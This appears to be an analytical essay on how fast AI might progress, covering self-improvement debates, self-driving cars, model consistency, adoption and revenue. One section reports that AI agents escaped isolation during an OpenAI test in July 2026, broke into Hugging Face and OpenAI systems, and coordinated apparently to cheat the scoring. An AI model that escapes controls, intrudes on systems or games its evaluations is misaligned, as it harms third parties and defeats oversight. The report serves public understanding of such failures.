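Long before these data existed, some sceptics expected AI research to get harder faster than AI could speed it up. In 2012 Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti proposed a "slowdown hypothesis". They accepted that human-like machines were possible, but thought the recent history of neuroscience and AI pointed towards slower progress rather than an intelligence explosion.

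Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied that such models leave out feedback. Human engineers' ability to improve a technology stays roughly constant, whereas a self-improving AI would get better at improving itself. He also argued that evolution did not take a hundred times as long to get from early hominids to humans as it took to get from the first brains to early hominids. For diminishing returns to intelligence to prevent this acceleration in AI, he reasoned, they would have to set in suddenly, just above the human level.

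Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear reactor in which each neutron produces 1.0006 new ones on average, so the number of neutrons doubles about every 1,150 generations. If each neutron produced 0.9994 instead, the number would halve over the same period. Feedback exists in both cases, but whether there is an explosion depends on whether the average is above 1. The same threshold applies to r. Evolution is weak evidence about r for AI, because natural selection doesn't use up a stock of easy research ideas as scientists do.

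### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) focuses on how long acceleration would have to last. Advocates of the hypothesis typically imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a period of fast growth isn't strong enough evidence for such a strong claim. In 1960 researchers fitted a similar curve to world population, which is now a little over 8 billion, and found that it would become infinite by 2026.

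Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the ones left are deeper and warier. One example is the growing research effort behind Moore's law.

That example supports Thorstad less than it seems. It shows that β is above zero, but acceleration requires only that β be less than λ, and Bloom and colleagues' β for chips is 0.2. If better chips had produced proportionally more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated even as their productivity fell. Drug research and the wider economy are better examples for Thorstad's side. The argument about duration is stronger, because one year at twice the usual pace is weak evidence that acceleration would continue through a thousandfold improvement. But AI could have very large effects well before that point.

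### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but expects much of the benefit to be lost. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he names three sources of loss.

Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a test score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Adding agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher can direct three or four at once, and some can direct thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. And people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing. Lambert therefore expects progress to look, in hindsight, closer to linear than exponential, even though 2026 would "feel like a huge step".

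In reply to the first objection, Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with major new ideas arriving years apart. In one experiment, its agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over well to full-size models. These limits are close to what Lambert would predict.

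His second objection depends on people continuing to direct the agents. Agents already hand work to other agents, so the limit of 300 tasks a day may not last, though research would still need varied ideas and compute.

Reed (2026) adds in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated researchers can improve only what they can measure. They could test a new training method on code, but no test they can run inside a data centre reliably shows whether a model has become better at running a company or negotiating a treaty. Reed points out that on a standard programming test, automatic graders accept many solutions that the software's maintainers would reject, and expects tests in less tidy fields to mislead AI researchers even more. If Reed is right, feedback could make AI much better at coding and AI research while other abilities lag behind. The measurement problem would not by itself stop AI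 research from accelerating, because experiments in that field show fairly quickly whether a method has worked.

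## Failures and accidents in AI

Engineering failures helped end the American nuclear boom, but the Comet crashes barely slowed the spread of jet airliners. AI has also had serious failures. Self-driving cars missed their promised dates by years, language models still get some simple questions wrong, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into another company's computers. These failures have delayed companies and ended some projects, but they have not stopped the technology from improving.

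### Self-driving cars

In October 2015 a Google car drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. Many companies expected a mass service within a few years.

| Year | Forecast or goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chris Urmson of Google wants to make a driving licence unnecessary for his son, who turns 16 in about 2020 | Waymo, the successor to Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 |
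| 2016 | Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| 2016 | Ford: mass-produced cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture in 2022 |
| 2017 | General Motors: robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
| 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar: up to 20,000 cars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 |

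These forecasters had seen working prototypes and guessed how long the remaining work would take, rather than extending a measured trend. Most of them were promoting a product. Their record is therefore weak evidence against extrapolation, but it shows that a working demonstration can be far from a dependable service. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so one trip through Austin could not show that a car was anywhere near that safe.

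In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

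Waymo kept expanding. In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California, a state record, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026) reports that the company was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas by October and added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week that month. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) cites a report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of this year. If it also reaches 20,000 by the end of 2027, it will have the fleet it described in 2018 about five years late. The business is still inefficient, because its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

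Waymo's own analysis of 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 found 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. At the average American rate, there would be only one or two deaths in that many miles, so the data can't yet show whether the cars also prevent deaths.

This was a delay, not a stall. Cruise did not recover from its accident, but Waymo kept growing after it. In May 2023 Waymo was giving about 10,000 rides a week across all its cities. To reach 357,000 a week in California alone, its rides had to double at least every eight months.

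### Consistency in language models

Language models have a similar gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants. Each model tried every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would answer all four variants in a set correctly on four tries each, or 16 right answers in total.

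The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The third column below shows what the stricter score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right, if errors were independent | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
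| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The measured scores are much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. This helps anyone who can identify and avoid those questions, but it also means that asking again may not help. With four tries at each question, GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one right answer 97.9% of the time, hardly better than with one try.

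The exam makes models look worse than they are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Individual testers also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right even after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three of four testers could answer. Nobody tested people on all four variants, so there is no human score comparable to the 86%.

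Consistency is also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra fell short on 16.6% of the sets and GPT-6.2 Astra on 7.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell short on 50.3% and Fable 5.2 on 26.3%. All four models came out after late July, so both companies roughly halved their failure rates within about four months. But progress may be slower on longer work. Kelly and colleagues cite a finding by Rabanser and colleagues that the consistency of AI agents has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

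### How small errors add up

An agent working on a long task may take hundreds of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. Suppose it makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and then notices and repairs a fraction c of those errors. If any unrepaired error is fatal and errors are independent, its chance of finishing n steps correctly is

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

The table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

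| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually fail a 100-step task if it never checks its work. If it repairs nine out of ten errors, or makes a tenth as many, it can handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

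METR's data don't fit the first row well, though critics sometimes use that row to argue that long tasks will stay out of reach. If fatal errors arrived at a constant rate, a model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on only 0.1% of ten-hour tasks (½ multiplied by itself ten times). On METR's fitted curve, the figure is about 12%. This could be because models repair some of their errors, or because some long tasks happen to be easy for AI.

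An AI system can correct a mistake only if it notices it. An agent that writes a program can run it and see it fail, but a model that miscounts the mugs in a picture gets no such signal. In *Humanity's First Exam*, giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its consistency on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55% to 98%, but on questions about images only from 67% to 70%. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Unreliability is therefore likely to hold AI back longest in work where mistakes only become apparent later.

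### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It had tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around the controls. They broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own research systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They were apparently trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could cheat.

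*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several causes of the incident, which the company called a "warning shot". Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI was not using the safeguards that protect its public products. One team had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what those signs meant.

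OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the models it was preparing to release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. In late August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Steven Adler, a former employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

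The pause had no lasting effect that outsiders can see. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. But OpenAI says the extra work delayed its research at significant cost, so its models might have been better without the incident.

### Lawsuits, opinion and reporting laws

According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A court could make such failures expensive, but it will probably take years to decide.

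The American public is already uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Many people inside the industry also want a way to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. Their stated reason is that AI may soon automate AI research.

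So far, state laws on AI accidents mostly require companies to report them, and are much lighter than the rules that followed Three Mile Island. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, an amount OpenAI was earning about every 20 minutes in February.

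### Anthropic's training delay

A company can also slow down before anything goes wrong. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wants to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

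The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues while the run is on hold. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, six weeks of research makes them about 23% more efficient, so the postponed run can achieve more with the same chips.

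Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, since a company can lose much of its lead over rivals even if the technology arrives at almost the same time as it would have otherwise.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model in research on improving AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects this to matter more, and estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The delay is no longer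 than that because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

### What the earlier cases suggest

In earlier technologies, the speed of recovery from a failure seemed to depend most on how long a new version took to build. This suggests that AI would recover quickly, because developers can revise a model within weeks and replace every copy at once. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software, because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin reported further violations afterwards, so the update didn't fully work, but Waymo could try another without rebuilding the cars.

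The cost of each unit gives reasons both for and against expecting failures to stall AI. A failed training run wastes money, but the chips can be reused. Data centres are more like nuclear plants, since each can cost tens of billions of dollars and needs local permission. They are also easy to see, so people angry about a software accident could direct their anger at the buildings. But unlike a half-built reactor, a data centre isn't tied to one design, so its owner can use it to run a different model.

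Engineers have had some success in isolating faults. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it, and found that its normal product safeguards reduced this tendency more than a hundredfold. But the company warns that future incidents may look different. METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes, and The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. No test yet shows that a model is safe enough, a difficulty regulators also had with nuclear reactors.

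Competition usually helps a technology survive one company's failure. California suspended Cruise but let Waymo keep operating, much as the authorities had grounded only the Comet. Competition helps less if every company's product has the same flaw. In one set of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models, from three different companies, failed the same variant. OpenAI expects many other developers' models to be capable of similar break-ins soon.

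A serious accident that exposed a flaw in all the leading models could lead a government to halt the whole industry, much as the American nuclear regulator halted reactor licensing in 1979. Amodei has proposed giving the US government the power to block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. If it blocked every developer's runs at once, without an agreed test for when they could resume, the pause could last years instead of weeks.

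## How fast AI is adopted, and whether that limits its progress

People may be slow to use AI even if nothing goes badly wrong. Its economic effects would then arrive late, as those of electric motors did. The best models might also improve more slowly, depending on how much their developers rely on their customers.

### The four stages of "normal technology"

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, makes the best-known case that AI will transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI has to go through the same stages as those technologies, and that something slows it down at every stage. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, which use software as the example.

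| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Models are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software made for each person or team | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

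On the first stage, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. They suspect that the field may now be making a similar mistake by sticking to the transformer.

At the second stage, the main problem is reliability. An agent that fails unpredictably is of little use for automation, even if it succeeds most of the time. The July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

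Safety concerns slow early adoption. For example, an American tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Mistakes like this are hard to find in complex models, so institutions that make important decisions about people often still use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

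Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan expects it to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

### Slow impact without a technical wall

Many readers turned to the essay *AI as Normal Technology* after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had probably misunderstood it. The two expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view.

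Narayanan goes further in the 2026 keynote, arguing that today's models could already transform the economy and that the obstacles are regulation, old computer systems and professional knowledge that nobody has written down. In his view, people would remove those obstacles over a couple of decades even if models stopped improving.

Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI starting to improve itself. But he doubts that self-improvement in a laboratory would be enough, because many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, often need clinical trials that involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

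Someone could therefore accept every forecast of METR's time horizons and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy.

### The case for faster adoption

Scott Alexander wrote the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025). He argues that they focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay for it, connect it to its records and train its staff. Meanwhile, its doctors can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether they have missed anything.

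Chatbots also need little new equipment. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the most out of electric motors, whereas office workers already have the computers and phones they need to use AI. Because AI can follow ordinary instructions, Alexander says, people can fit it into their work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. He accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where AI needs robots or refitted factories.

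AI may also help with its own installation. An agent that writes software can write the code that connects it to a company's records, and Alexander expects AI to help with bureaucratic obstacles too. Earlier technologies couldn't do this; an electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory that used it. This seems the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than they did, but it applies more to technical obstacles than to legal ones, because an agent can draft an application to a regulator but can't make the regulator approve it.

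Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI rarely speeds up the parts of a job that limit how fast it gets done. In software engineering, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made writing and debugging ten times faster and changed nothing else, the whole job would be only 1.4 times faster.

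Narayanan and Kapoor didn't answer Alexander point by point, because they think the two sides disagree about which questions matter. Alexander's central question is whether AI will start improving itself within about two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement matters much less, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology. The two sides did write a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Alexander's side expects AI to radically transform the world within a decade and Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth.

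### Trying AI, using it and depending on it

Both sides cite adoption statistics, but these often measure different things. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish diffusion from deployment, which only makes a product available. They accept that instant deployment has probably sped up diffusion slightly.

Two studies of doctors give opposite impressions of how fast medicine is changing. Alexander cites one in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions were different, so both figures could be right.

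The number of hours people spend using AI is more informative than the number who have tried it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all work hours. The survey's authors estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the share of hours, so the calculation is

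productivity gain = share of work hours × gain per hour

with a gain of 25% for each hour of use. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working time to raise productivity by 10%.

Later rounds of the same survey, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found that about 55% of adults under 65 used AI in August 2025, and that workers spent 5.7% of their hours using it. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, overall productivity rises by about 1.4%. But only just under 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that month that they used AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4% two years earlier. Firms that had connected AI to their own software, however, delegated whole tasks to it in 77% of their use, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025.

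Product design can also change these figures quickly. In a 2025 conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan noted that less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of its paying users used reasoning models on a given day, about a year after OpenAI first released them. He took this as a sign of how slowly people change their habits. But much of the delay came from requiring users to choose the model from a menu, which most never did. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, the use of reasoning models rose dramatically.

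Early growth was also a poor guide to later growth. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, had only 200 million a year later. They said the curve had "bent sharply", and they were right that growth in the first two months mainly reflected curiosity. But by October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users.

### Fast revenue growth, small productivity gains

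Revenue has grown much faster than the survey figures. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

The effect on the wider economy is harder to see. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that gain comes from building AI's equipment, not from using AI. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan reported that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs. Economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even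 in some occupations that had seemed easy to automate.

These findings are compatible with fast revenue growth. A hundred billion dollars of revenue is only about 0.3% of US GDP. Even if every customer were American and got three times the value of what they paid, that value would be less than 1% of GDP. AI companies can therefore grow very fast for several years before economists can measure much of a change in productivity. The J-curve could hide some of the gains for longer.

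The economic data so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They would also fit the early part of a much faster change, because revenue that triples every year stays small until shortly before it becomes very large.

### Revenue that pays for computing power

Slow adoption could slow progress in frontier AI by leaving developers with too little money for chips, but chips are currently scarcer than money. Tunguz quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon in *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (2026) as saying that demand exceeds their companies' computing capacity. Amazon's head expects the shortage to continue into 2027. Both executives have an interest in saying that demand is high, but the rising price of renting AI chips supports their claim.

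Suppose a developer rents its computers and spends a constant share of its revenue on them. If computing power per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, the developer's revenue must grow about 2.7-fold a year for its computing power to grow fourfold. Revenue has recently grown faster than that. Anthropic's revenue rose more than fivefold in the six months to May 2026.

This will be hard to keep up. The table starts from Todd's $100 billion and shows what OpenAI and Anthropic would need between them. The last two columns show how many customers that would take if each paid $20 a month, a typical price for a personal subscription, or if employers paid $1,000 a month for each worker.

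| July | Revenue needed | Customers at $20 a month | Workers at $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $100 billion | 420 million | 8 million |
| 2027 | $270 billion | 1.1 billion | 22 million |
| 2028 | $710 billion | 3 billion | 59 million |
| 2029 | $1,900 billion | 7.9 billion | 158 million |

To bring in the necessary revenue by 2029, personal subscriptions would have to reach almost everyone alive, or employers would have to pay $1,000 a month each for about as many workers as the United States has. Employer spending on that scale would require the kind of organisational change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. But the revenue needed over the next year or two could come from a fairly small number of heavy users, such as programmers, so slow adoption by hospitals and schools would make little difference in that period.

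Revenue would therefore start to limit computing power if it grew less than about 2.7-fold a year and investors did not cover the difference. The next table shows how slower growth in computing power would lengthen METR's time-horizon doubling time of about 3.6 months. It links the time horizon to effective compute as Whitfill and colleagues do, and starts with computing power growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold. The third column assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace, and the last column assumes that their improvement slows in proportion to the growth in computing power.

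| Yearly growth in revenue | Growth in computing power | Doubling time, algorithms unaffected | Doubling time, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 4.0 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 4.4 months | 6.2 months |
| None | 1.5-fold | 5.2 months | 12 months |

If revenue only doubled each year, the slowdown would be small. Even if revenue stopped growing, the time horizon would double at least about once a year, provided developers could keep spending as much as before.

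That condition might not hold, because investors are paying for chips in the expectation of future sales. Suppose a developer spends twice its revenue and borrows half of the money. If lenders stop because sales are disappointing, it has to halve its spending at once. With flat revenue, it would take about 1.7 years for chips to become cheap enough to restore its previous computing power, though rents would probably fall in such a slump and shorten the wait. Slow adoption therefore threatens frontier capability mainly when it falls short of what investors have already paid for.

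### Data that only use can provide

Developers also learn from how people use their products. Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Cotra describes two ways this could slow progress. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may refuse to be test subjects while a system still makes mistakes.

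The original essay contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. AlphaZero could play as many games as its computers allowed. Self-driving cars had to improve on real roads, where crashes hurt people, and that took over two decades.

The same problem arises whenever a developer has to show that an AI system is safe. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in N uses, the developer needs about 3N uses without a failure. For one failure in 10,000, that means about 30,000 uses. A hospital trial with 100 uses a day would take 300 days to reach that number, while a product with a million uses a day would take less than an hour. Slow adoption in high-stakes work can therefore cause further delay, because cautious institutions use the system too little to produce the evidence that others like them need before adopting it.

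Alexander replies that the amount of real-world data a system needs is not fixed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would not need decades. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of conversations a day to learn from. But privacy rules and companies' reluctance to share limit how much real-world data developers can use, and nobody knows when AI will learn as efficiently as people do.

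This link probably affects some abilities much more than others. Developers can test a model's code without any customers, but, as Reed pointed out, they can't test its ability to run a company that way. If adoption is slow, frontier models could keep improving at programming and mathematics while their progress in medicine or management is held back by a lack of experience.

### Public consent

Adoption affects how willing the public is to let developers build data centres and train models. People who use AI every day have something to lose from a ban. If few people benefit from AI, not many will defend data centres against complaints about noise and electricity bills. But fast adoption could also turn people against AI if many of them lost their jobs to it. Narayanan warned in the keynote that if AI researchers simply accept that AI will do much of their work, the political backlash will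 be stronger than today's.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that criminals, unlike companies, don't need to reorganise before they can use AI, so the harms of a new model could arrive well before most of its benefits. They want governments to strengthen society's defences early, and warn that politicians will otherwise feel forced into harsher measures, such as restricting which models companies may release. If that happened, slow adoption would have helped to slow progress in frontier capability, even though developers had plenty of money and data.

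### Developers as their own first users

All three links matter less if AI speeds up AI research itself, because developers can then improve their models by using them in-house. Alexander's argument depends on adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies matter most. Their staff know how to use the models, few regulations stand in their way, and they can start using a new model before anyone else can buy it. METR found that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic, which suggests that this is happening even though most American firms may still make little use of AI.

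Narayanan and Kapoor doubt how far AI self-improvement can go. In August 2026 they published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, based on two case studies. The keynote argues that self-improvement will work best where a computer can check the result, as with a model's speed and efficiency, and much less well for creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly.

In-house use also doesn't pay for chips. Governments might, but the contracts Alexander mentions, which the American military signed with four AI companies in 2025, were worth $800 million in total. That is less than a thousandth of what the industry now spends on chips and data centres in a year. Developers that use their own models can do without most of the public's data and habits, but they still need customers or investors to pay for the computers, unless AI improves algorithms fast enough for developers to keep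 making progress on the chips they already have.
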